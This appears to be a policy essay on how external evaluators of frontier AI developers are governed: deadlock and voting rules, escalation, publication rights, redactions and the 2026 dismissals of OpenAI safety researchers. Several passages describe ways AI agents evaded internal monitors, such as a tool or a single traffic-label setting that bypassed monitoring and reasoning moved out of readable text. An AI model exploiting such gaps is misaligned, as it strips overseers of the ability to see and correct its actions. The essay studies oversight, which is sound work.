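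Antitrust law is a more technical obstacle, especially in the US. It could forbid competitors to share information or pause development together, as well as forbid the consortium's fixed prices. A joint pause looks particularly risky because, from the outside, it is an agreement between rivals to hold back their products. Ball sees this objection as a reason to create a shared body, since companies that exchange safety information directly could get into legal trouble and so need a government or private intermediary. An intermediary probably solves the problem for warnings about a newly found danger. It is less likely to be enough for a joint pause, which, like fixed prices, would probably need an exemption or a legal mandate.

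The most serious objection to shared boards is that they can't make anyone obey. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while it can still make a difference, with consequences for people who fail to act. None of the consortium, ARC Evals' committee and California's working groups meets this definition.

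They also distrust committees in general, because a group can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody has to answer for a mistake. They want a named person behind every important decision, a record of who challenged it, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A shared board could meet much of this by recording how each member voted and why, and naming the person who has to carry out its decisions. Those terms would make it harder to attract members, particularly evaluators who hope to work with the same companies again.

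A board without legal powers can still gain influence if cooperating with it gets companies something they want. Ball proposes protection from lawsuits, which might attract developers but would make it harder for people they injure to get compensation. Belfield proposes controlling access to advanced computer chips. Countries could import them only if the international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI, and governments could withhold large numbers of chips from companies that refused oversight. This would put strong pressure on developers, who can't easily train a frontier model without the chips. But the plan requires the countries that control the chip supply to agree, and Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would weaken if better algorithms or scattered data centres let developers manage without huge concentrations of chips.

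Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company could sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the authority to stop a release or a training run, which wouldn't need an international agreement or a new law. If the supervisor were a shared board, the contract could turn the board's advice into an obligation that a court might enforce. The company would still choose whether to sign, and it would have the most reason to let the contract expire just after the board had used its power.

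## How deadlocks are prevented and broken

An outside board's power to stop a release achieves little if its members can't agree on when to use it. An evaluator and a developer can also deadlock long before a board hears about their dispute. In a deadlock, the people who must agree on a decision don't. The developer can usually carry on with the model in the meantime, so a deadlock often has the same effect as a decision to let the developer proceed.

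### Where the parties get stuck

Charnock and colleagues expect developers and embedded evaluators to disagree about extra access, when the evidence is sufficient, and whether a change inside the company calls for a new review. The two sides may also interpret a danger threshold differently, and a vote on a shared board can tie.

| Dispute | Example | What happens if nobody gives way |
|---|---|---|
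| More access | The evaluator wants to fine-tune the model, and the developer says the test doesn't require it | The evaluator works without it |
| Enough evidence | The evaluator wants to rerun a failed test, and the developer thinks the results are clear | A fixed-length assessment ends on the planned date, while a flexible one may have no clear end |
| A new review | The developer gives its internal agents a new tool, which may make earlier findings out of date | There is no review |
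| A danger threshold | The threshold says "many" hardened systems, and the model has broken into two | The developer's reading stands |
| A tied board | Three members vote for a motion and three against | The motion fails |

Most of these outcomes suit the developer, because it doesn't need anyone's agreement to continue.

Agreeing on details in advance prevents some disputes. For assessments of flexible length, Charnock and colleagues suggest either a maximum length or a rule that both sides must agree to any extension. The second option, however, lets the developer veto extra time. If a major increase in capability is supposed to trigger a review, someone still has to decide what counts as major. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that rules only shift discretion to the people who define the trigger, measure it and check whether the company has reached it.

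### A constructed example with nine seats

Imagine a board that decides whether a developer must give evaluators more access. Developers, evaluators and governments have three seats each, and each group votes as a bloc. (The board and its numbers are invented.)

Let *n* be the number of members who can vote, *q* the number of votes a motion needs, and *s* the size of a bloc. If the bloc votes against a motion, at most *n* − *s* members can vote for it. The bloc can therefore block the motion alone if *n* − *s* < *q*.

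| Who votes | *n* | *q* | Votes left without one bloc of three | Can that bloc block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups, simple majority | 9 | 5 | 6 | No |
| All three groups, higher bar | 9 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Evaluators and governments only | 6 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Evaluators, governments and an independent chair | 7 | 4 | 4 | No |

When a motion needs five votes, evaluators and governments can outvote the developers by six to three. Any group can block a motion that needs seven, because the other two have only six votes between them. The higher threshold ensures that decisions have wide support, but it also lets developers refuse access to their own models.

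Suppose the developers must withdraw from the vote, which is called recusal, because they have an obvious conflict of interest. Six voters remain, and a simple majority is now four. If the evaluators vote yes and the governments vote no, the motion fails. Recusal has created a deadlock, because each group can now block the other, which neither could do while the developers were voting. The rules must also specify whether *q* falls when members withdraw. If it stayed at five, any two of the six remaining members could block a motion, because the other four would be one vote short.

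Adding an independent chair raises the number of voters to seven, and a motion still needs four votes. No bloc can stop a motion alone any more, but the chair decides every three-to-three split, so the chair's appointment matters more than any other. If the developers choose the chair, they regain much of the influence they lost by withdrawing. If the governments choose someone loyal to them, they control four of the seven votes and can pass any motion without the evaluators.

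Evaluators and governments could choose the chair together, for a fixed term and before any dispute arises. They would need a fallback in case they couldn't agree, and a deputy in case the chair fell ill or had a conflict of interest, because without a chair the board again has six voters. Another solution is to replace the three developers with substitutes who have no conflict. The board then keeps nine voters and *q* = 5, so no bloc has a veto, but this requires three more independent experts in a field that has few.

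Sometimes a veto is worth having. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite rocket launches, where every station must answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A board could set *q* according to which mistake would be worse. With seven voters, it might require four votes to order a test but six to clear a model for release after a test has found a serious danger. Any two members could then block the release, because only five votes would remain. That would protect well against a rash release, but a rival company could delay a competitor's model by winning over just two members.

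### What happens when nobody decides

A default rule determines what happens if there is no decision. It matters most when time is short, as under the US executive order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before other trusted partners get it.

Suppose an evaluator has 30 days. On day 6 it asks for a version without safeguards, which it would take 15 days to test. The developer asks for a justification, consults its security staff and offers something narrower. On day 18 it agrees to the original request. Only 13 days remain, so the evaluator can't finish, even though the developer never refused anything. (This example is also invented.)

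Delay favours the developer here because the evaluator has no access until both sides agree, and the release goes ahead on schedule. Other default rules would change who pays for the delay:

- **Access begins after three days unless the developer gives a reason for refusing.** The evaluator could start on day 9 and finish on day 23. But security staff who have to decide quickly might refuse out of caution.
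- **The clock stops during a dispute.** The 12 lost days go back into the testing period, so the developer pays for its own slowness. The evaluator, however, could hold up the release by asking for one thing after another.
- **The clock stops for no more than ten days in total.** The evaluator would have 23 days left on day 18, which is enough for the test, and neither side could stall for long.

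A capped pause seems the fairest of these, but it works only if the developer has made a binding promise to wait. In a voluntary scheme the developer can release the model anyway.

The default outcome when a check or decision is late can protect the public at one stage and the company at another. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step, such as training a new generation of models. If the checks aren't finished, the next step waits. They would make this rule binding only later, by contract. They compare it to quarantine, when ships waited outside a harbour because checking them took longer than sailing. They also propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. If that body failed to act, the stop would end and the company could continue.

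The wording of a motion can also matter when a board ties. If the motion was "grant the access", the evaluator doesn't get it. A tie on "refuse the access" means the board hasn't refused, but it may not have granted access either.

### Three against three at the Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has had trouble with deadlocks for years. According to Garrett (2025), in *Federal Election Commission*, no more than three of its six members may belong to one party, and most important actions, including investigations and penalties, need four votes. The commission has usually had three Democrats and three Republicans, so neither party can take these actions without a vote from the other.

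The rules alone don't determine how often deadlocks happen. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the commission tied on 1% of its 2,600 enforcement votes in the four years to 2007. In the next four years it voted on only 760 cases and tied on more than 13%. The three-to-three structure was the same in both periods, so the difference probably came from how members chose to vote.

Later figures depend heavily on what counts as a deadlock. *Supplemental Responses*, by the three Republican commissioners, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, gives data on 451 cases that the commission discussed in closed session and had closed by May 2023. In 289 of them (64%), at least one vote ended with neither side getting four votes. In 64 cases (14%), every substantive vote ended that way. The commissioners argue that these figures exaggerate the problem, partly because members sometimes propose motions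 they expect to lose in order to put their views on record. The count also leaves out 168 cases that the commission settled without a discussion. Including them lowers the shares to 46.7% and 10.3%.

The 10.3% is probably the best estimate of how often members failed to agree on anything of substance, but it counts trivial and important cases equally. In Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature* (2023), Representative Joseph Morelle complains of deadlock "especially on the most important issues". An AI board that agreed in nine cases out of ten could still fail badly if it tied over the one dangerous model.

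Commissioners also disagree about what a tie means. In the FEC's *Statement on Voting Decisions* (2022), Commissioner Ellen Weintraub objects to colleagues who suggested that a case is over even when a motion to dismiss it fails. She argues that the commission "acts only through its votes", so a case is not dismissed without enough votes. In a court brief, the Institute for Free Speech (2026) argues that courts confuse the number of votes needed to enforce or dismiss a case, and that a vote to close the file is not a judgement on the merits. Congress created the commission in 1974, and lawyers still dispute its default rule. An AI board could avoid much of this by stating in its charter what happens when a vote is tied.

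Vacancies make matters worse because the commission always needs four votes, however many members it has. With four members, any one of them can block a decision. With three, the commission can't take most decisions, which happened for the fourth time in spring 2025. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that by October 2026 only two members remained. The commission had not resolved an enforcement case since May 2025, and its backlog had grown in a year from 154 cases to 307. Recusals could paralyse an AI board in the same way if its rules required a fixed number of votes.

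UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that 95 cases were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court. A long enough delay would spare the accused those penalties, just as a dismissal would. Adav Noti, a former lawyer at the commission, told CBS News that the standstill had led to "more boundary-pushing than we would otherwise see".

FEC members can stay on after their terms end until a successor arrives, which helps keep seats occupied. This doesn't help when members resign, and new members need the Senate's approval. In *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, Greenwood (2026) reports that former Republican commissioners warned that Democrats could hold up the president's nominees "indefinitely". The reliability of a rule for filling empty seats therefore depends on the body that has to approve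 the appointments.

Some people think tied votes are worth keeping. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) quotes Senator Alan Cranston, who warned when the commission was created that it could become "a tool for harassment by future imperial presidents". If enforcement needs votes from both parties, neither can easily turn the commission against its opponents.

The Investigative Reporting Workshop describes a proposal to cut the commission to five members, with no more than two from any party and one independent to break ties. If three votes were enough for a decision, neither party could block one alone, because the other three members could outvote its two. The For the People Act, a voting bill that passed the House but not the Senate, would have made this change. That bill and the later Freedom to Vote Act would also have extended the time limit for enforcing the law from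 five years to ten, which would make stalling less useful. Senator Mitch McConnell called the For the People Act "a partisan power grab". The nine-seat example makes his objection easier to understand, since the fight over the commission would become a fight over who picks the independent.

One member who breaks with their bloc can end a deadlock and change policy quickly, even if the voting rules stay the same. AllSides' *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (2024) describes how one Democrat began voting with three Republicans to loosen limits on political fundraising and spending.

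The case for tolerating ties is weaker for decisions about access to an AI model. When the FEC ties, it leaves alone a campaign that may be innocent, but when an AI board ties over a test, people may end up using a model that no outsider has examined properly. Cranston's fear applies more to bans and penalties, because a government in conflict with an AI company could use a friendly board against it. A board should therefore probably need fewer votes to order a test than to punish a company.

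### Equal votes and neutral arbitrators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest protecting an AI consortium from its biggest funders by adopting CERN's rule, which gives each member state one vote regardless of how much it pays.

Giving each member one vote would help keep a large funder from blocking decisions alone. Suppose an organisation with 20 members needs 80% of the votes for a decision. If votes were proportional to funding, a member that paid 25% of the budget could block a motion alone, because the others would have only 75%. With one vote each, a motion would need 16 votes, so it would take five members to block it. (These numbers are invented and are not CERN's.) This would matter for a consortium that depended on a few rich developers, but it wouldn't prevent ties, since 20 members could still split ten to ten.

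Arbitration, in which two sides let private judges settle their dispute, breaks ties by adding a neutral person. On a typical three-member panel, each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who chairs. Two votes are enough for a decision, so neither side's appointee can block one alone. If both appointees favour the side that chose them, the chair decides. Under the UN's model law on commercial arbitration, a court or another authority can appoint the chair if the two arbitrators can't agree on one within 30 days.

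Those 30 days would use up the whole testing period in the earlier example. An evaluation contract would need to name an adjudicator before testing began and give that person perhaps two or three days to rule. The adjudicator would have to understand the technology, be trusted with the developer's secrets and have no ties to either side, so few people would qualify.

An adjudicator would also be more useful for some disputes than others. It may need only a few days to decide whether a contract covers a request for activity logs. But whether a model has crossed a danger threshold may depend on tests that nobody has run yet. The adjudicator can't supply that missing evidence, though it could order the developer to allow the tests.

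### Remedies compared

| Remedy | Does it produce a decision? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for refusal | No | Nobody has to judge whether the reasons are good |
| Deadlines | Only with a default rule | They may encourage hasty refusals |
| Outside adjudicator | Yes, if both sides have agreed to obey | The adjudicator needs secret information and has to work fast |
| Published dissent | No | It may come too late, and the evaluator needs the right to publish |
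| Escalation to the company's board | Often, if the directors are willing to overrule managers | The directors also have duties to the company |
| Escalation to government | Only if officials have the power to act | Developers may be less willing to invite evaluators in |
| Legal order | Yes, if the law covers the case | The regulator may be slow, or deadlocked itself |

Requiring written reasons is the least burdensome remedy. A developer that has to explain a refusal needs a reason it can defend later, perhaps to its own board. Charnock and colleagues would apply this requirement to both access requests and evaluators' recommendations, with the company publishing its reasons for rejecting any of them. However, their proposal sets no deadline for answering a request, so in the 30-day example the reasons could arrive on day 29. It also doesn't name anyone to judge the answer.

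For assessments that end in a public report, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, which lets readers see that the evaluator and the developer drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The FEC's record suggests that public dissent alone isn't enough to prevent deadlock, since its members have criticised each other in public for years and still tied. A company that needs to reassure customers may be more sensitive to criticism than a commissioner is, but it can also decide that an early release is worth a few bad headlines.

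### The escalation ladder

Escalation moves a dispute to someone with more authority. Charnock and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The evaluator reports its findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to oversee the company's response.
2. If a concern is serious or remains unresolved, it goes to the company's board or another oversight body.
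3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, a government body receives a largely unredacted report.

The senior employee may have reasons to play down a costly finding, or too little influence to get it acted on. The board has more authority, but someone must decide when a concern is serious enough to send to it. Charnock and colleagues call this an important question and leave it open. They also note that an evaluator who visits only periodically may not learn until the next visit that the company has done nothing.

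They recommend taking the first two steps now and adding escalation to government as embedded assessments mature. While assessments are voluntary, a company that fears being reported to the authorities may decline to host one. But without the government step, directors who side with their managers have the last word. The agreement could limit the risk to the company by defining which cases can be reported, which body receives the report and what the evaluator must leave out. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation, including when the agreed procedure has failed.

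Rosenbacke and colleagues would set a time limit for each step. A dispute would go from a senior person to the board and then to an independent body outside the company. At the top would be someone who didn't report to the chief executive and could stop a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated level of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
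- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

They don't suggest how long each step should take, but the ladder's usefulness could depend on it. Three ten-day steps would take up the evaluator's entire 30-day window. With two-day steps, the evaluator would have an answer within a week, but directors would have to be available at short notice.

The person at the top may also hesitate to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They therefore want supervisors to record decisions not to act, so that others can review them. If someone overrides a stop, the public should learn who did it and why, and the company should have a right to a fast appeal.

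A regulator can break a deadlock that no contract covers, as long as it can reach a decision itself. The FEC has legal powers but has been unable to use them for long periods. US law lets people go to court if the commission dismisses their complaint or fails to act on it. An AI law could give evaluators a similar right when a regulator ignores a serious warning. Another option is to let a single official decide, as the FRONTIER Act would by letting the secretary of commerce suspend a model. This avoids tied votes, but a president can put pressure on one official more easily than on a board.

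### What the AI proposals specify

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that their consortium adopt its first standards by consensus. In the formula, this means *q* = *n*, so any member could block any of those standards. They say the consortium needs an effective way to make decisions, but not what should happen if its members can't agree.

Charnock and colleagues come closer to a working rule for disputes between one evaluator and one developer. They provide the escalation ladder and a default of granting extra access unless there is a specific reason not to. But if the developer gives a poor reason and its board supports it, the evaluator still has no access. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for the developer's response to an assessor's report and for the assessor's reply, which would at least stop either side from delaying indefinitely.

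Rosenbacke and colleagues propose the broadest set of measures, with time limits, an independent body, an emergency stop and a right of appeal. But they leave the detailed rules for later, including how much evidence a stop would require and how long it would last. They also want the binding stops to take effect only after a set number of companies have signed up, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind its rivals. However, this allows every company to wait for the others. In the meantime, they want each company to publish its own limits, so that it would have to explain itself if it crossed them.

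## Who controls what is published

An evaluator that loses a dispute with a developer can tell the public about it only if its contract lets it publish. Most readers will never see what the evaluator saw, so they depend on the published report. Editorial control, the power to decide what that report says, therefore matters almost as much as access.

### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. At every level, the developer gets the full findings in private.

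| What the public gets | What a reader can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that outsiders came | Everything |
| A statement that the review took place | Which company the evaluators reviewed, why and when | Every finding |
| A summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Most of the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and reasoning as well | Whatever the developer has redacted |

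A bare statement that an evaluation took place is probably the most misleading form of disclosure. A company could announce that evaluators had spent three weeks in its offices, and many readers would assume that it had passed. A summary is better, but the developer and the evaluators have to agree on what belongs in it. The developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed a serious weakness.

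A detailed report takes longer to prepare and contains more information that attackers could use. Charnock and colleagues still recommend one at least every quarter, because it lets readers tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one.

Another option is an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous developer to host its first assessment, but the developer would have most reason to use the clause when the findings were worst. If a contract contains such a clause, the public should at least know that, so that readers don't mistake a statement giving only the purpose and dates for good news.

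### A draft report, step by step

Suppose an evaluator has tested the system that monitors a developer's internal AI agents. Its draft says that agents can avoid the monitor by using a tool called Relay, that Relay carries 8% of the company's agent traffic, and that the monitor missed 30 of 40 harmful actions sent that way. (The case is invented.)

1. The evaluator sends the draft to the developer, which has ten days to point out errors and request redactions.
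2. The developer says that Relay's share is 6%. It asks the evaluator to remove the tool's name, because the flaw isn't fixed yet, and the 30 missed actions, because customers would misunderstand the number.
3. The evaluator checks the logs and corrects the share. It changes "Relay" to "an internal tool" but keeps the 30 missed actions, because the number is embarrassing without being secret.
4. The published report carries a note saying that the evaluator removed one name at the developer's request and that this doesn't affect its conclusions.

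If the developer had also insisted on removing the 6% figure as commercially sensitive, readers could not have told whether the flaw exposed a little of the company's agent activity or most of it. The evaluator would then have needed to state in the note that an important number was missing.

In practice, redaction notes tend to be broader. In its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. This is useful, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what is important. Charnock and colleagues point out that some supporting context was removed from the report without any mark showing where.

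Delaying publication is sometimes an alternative to redaction. After its pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR gave the company a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of METR's own staff. In May, METR published more of the findings. One was that part of the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass that part entirely. A developer can evidently accept a specific public account of a flaw, at least after a couple of months.

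Comments on wording are harder to control than redactions. METR and Redwood Research said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. Such changes often improve a report, but they can also soften it, and a redaction note wouldn't reveal them. A good remedy is to show what changed. When METR (2026) updated its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, it also published the original and an appendix on the differences.

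An evaluator can also check what a developer removes from its own reports. METR (2026) read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria. In its later review of the automated-research argument, METR (2026) considered five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

### The negotiations in October 2026

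When Amodei promised in September to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Under his proposal, the company could redact certain kinds of sensitive information, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

In the private talks, however, both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

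Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, according to one person familiar with them. Reuters reported no similar progress at OpenAI.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

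These replies only partly contradict the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI denied only one form of control. A company that can redact anything confidential doesn't need to approve the full text, because almost everything an evaluator sees inside the company is confidential.

Existing contracts can have the same effect. Reuters saw one that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal between businesses, but in a model evaluation they can let the company block publication of the findings.

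### What evaluators could publish by late November

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-level access.

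The table compares METR's terms with others from 2026.

| Evaluator and subject | The developer's power over the text | What the evaluator can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond an agreed description of the work | How significant they are |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement |
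| SecureBio on Anthropic's biological and chemical risks | Anthropic has to approve publication | Not announced |
| METR on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic can redact information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether they were justified |
| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
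| Apollo Research on models that work against their developer | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect its conclusions |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company saying it can't veto publication. SecureBio has much weaker rights, although its subject, biological and chemical weapons, is central to dangerous-capability evaluation. Anthropic has a good reason to check such a report for dangerous details, but a right to approve the whole report goes further than that. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

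OpenAI's terms improved during 2026, but from a low starting point. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. They also couldn't independently disclose redactions, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account of its normal practice. They expected future evaluations to be more open.

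OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the next agreements on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has editorial control, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so this rule would have stopped METR and Redwood from publishing their findings about it.

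Transluce will also report which additional access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Other evaluators should do the same, because a redaction note covers only what the evaluator saw. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is less public. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, the work is mainly for the company's own researchers, though some findings will be published.

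Transluce's team was due to start in early December and Apollo's project lasts four months, so in late November it was still too early to tell how OpenAI would use its power to redact.

### When the secret is also the evidence

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Suppose a developer changes its model's architecture so that the model does more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in readable text. The model gets cheaper to run, and rivals would like to know how. But monitors that read the model's reasoning now catch 50% of bad behaviour instead of 80%, and the evaluator traces the drop to the new architecture. (This case is invented too.)

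Amodei's list of what can be redacted covers information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to someone else. The architecture is clearly commercially sensitive, so the developer can remove the cause of the problem from the report. It might also try to remove the 50% figure, since customers care how well the monitors work. A list of specific secrets, such as model weights and training methods, would be harder to interpret too broadly, but it would probably still include the architecture.

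A ban on removing unfavourable findings protects a figure, such as a 50% catch rate, better than it protects the explanation for it. Motive is hard to prove because a developer can nearly always give a second reason for a redaction. One practical test is whether the developer would object to the same detail in a favourable report. For example, a developer that advertised its catch rate when it was 80% can't credibly claim the rate is secret when it is 50%.

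If a regulator received an unredacted copy, someone with legal power could read the whole explanation and ask whether other models have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department one, but the present agreements are weaker. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which isn't a public authority. Even a regulator's copy wouldn't help customers or a rival that is about to make the same change.

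Together, the three rules work fairly well here. The public learns that the catch rate fell to 50% because of a design change that the developer keeps secret. Readers learn from a note that they can't judge how easy the problem is to fix, and the regulator gets the details.

The rules fail when the conclusion itself reveals the secret. A rival might guess from a one-sentence conclusion that the new model reasons outside its text. Withholding the conclusion would hide a risk from the public, but publishing it could encourage others to build models that are just as hard to monitor. Neither the developer nor the evaluator is well placed to settle this alone, so it is a good case for an outside adjudicator, who could also resolve other deadlocks.

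None of the rules helps if the evaluator never sees the secret. Anthropic does not share model architecture even with METR, so METR might measure the drop in such a case without learning its cause.

### Legal protection for evaluators

The safe harbour that Charnock and colleagues propose for testing would also cover findings that an evaluator reports through the agreed process.

Security researchers already have something similar. A 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* promises not to sue people for accidental, good-faith violations while they look for security flaws. It treats their work as authorised under US computer-crime law and waives terms of service that would interfere with it. In return, researchers must keep a flaw secret until OpenAI allows them to publish it. OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days, but the policy doesn't say that they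 can publish if it takes longer.

That policy would be a poor fit for embedded evaluators. It requires researchers who come across source code or model weights to stop testing, delete what they have and report it, but an embedded evaluator may need to read source code to do the job. An evaluation contract therefore needs its own safe harbour, ideally with a date after which the evaluator can publish even if the company hasn't replied.

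A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from inviting a different evaluator next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In its open letter on minimum conditions, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliation, and more than 200 researchers had signed the letter by mid-October. But retaliation is hard to prove when the evaluator has no right to another invitation.

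### Staff who speak to evaluators

Rules about conversations between employees and evaluators also affect what reaches the public. Anthropic says its staff can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

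Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much tighter. Besides the approved list of employees, they restrict what Apollo can publish from its conversations with them. Apollo can publish information only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing a rumour or one person's misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that might embarrass it most. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a real safeguard, although readers still won't know what the employee said.

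OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026, while it was negotiating with evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak said he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job", and believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.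 He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company's statement that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

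Nobody has publicly established what information the three allegedly shared, who received it, or which rule it broke. It isn't known whether OpenAI had authorised any of it as part of their work, or whether it tolerated similar conduct by other employees. The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have told it something the rules didn't allow. OpenAI may also have found a real violation and punished it more harshly because the researchers were critics. No independent body has published a finding.

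Whichever account is right, the dismissals may have made other employees more guarded. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues feared that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders, though this is one side's account. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to distance itself from METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors.

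Clear written rules would protect both companies and their employees. A company could list what employees must not share, let them discuss everything else with approved evaluators, and promise written reasons if it accused someone of breaking the rules. An employee could then check the list before answering a question. Whistleblowing rights would still matter for anything on the list, but a law that protects reports to a regulator may not cover a conversation with a private group such as METR.
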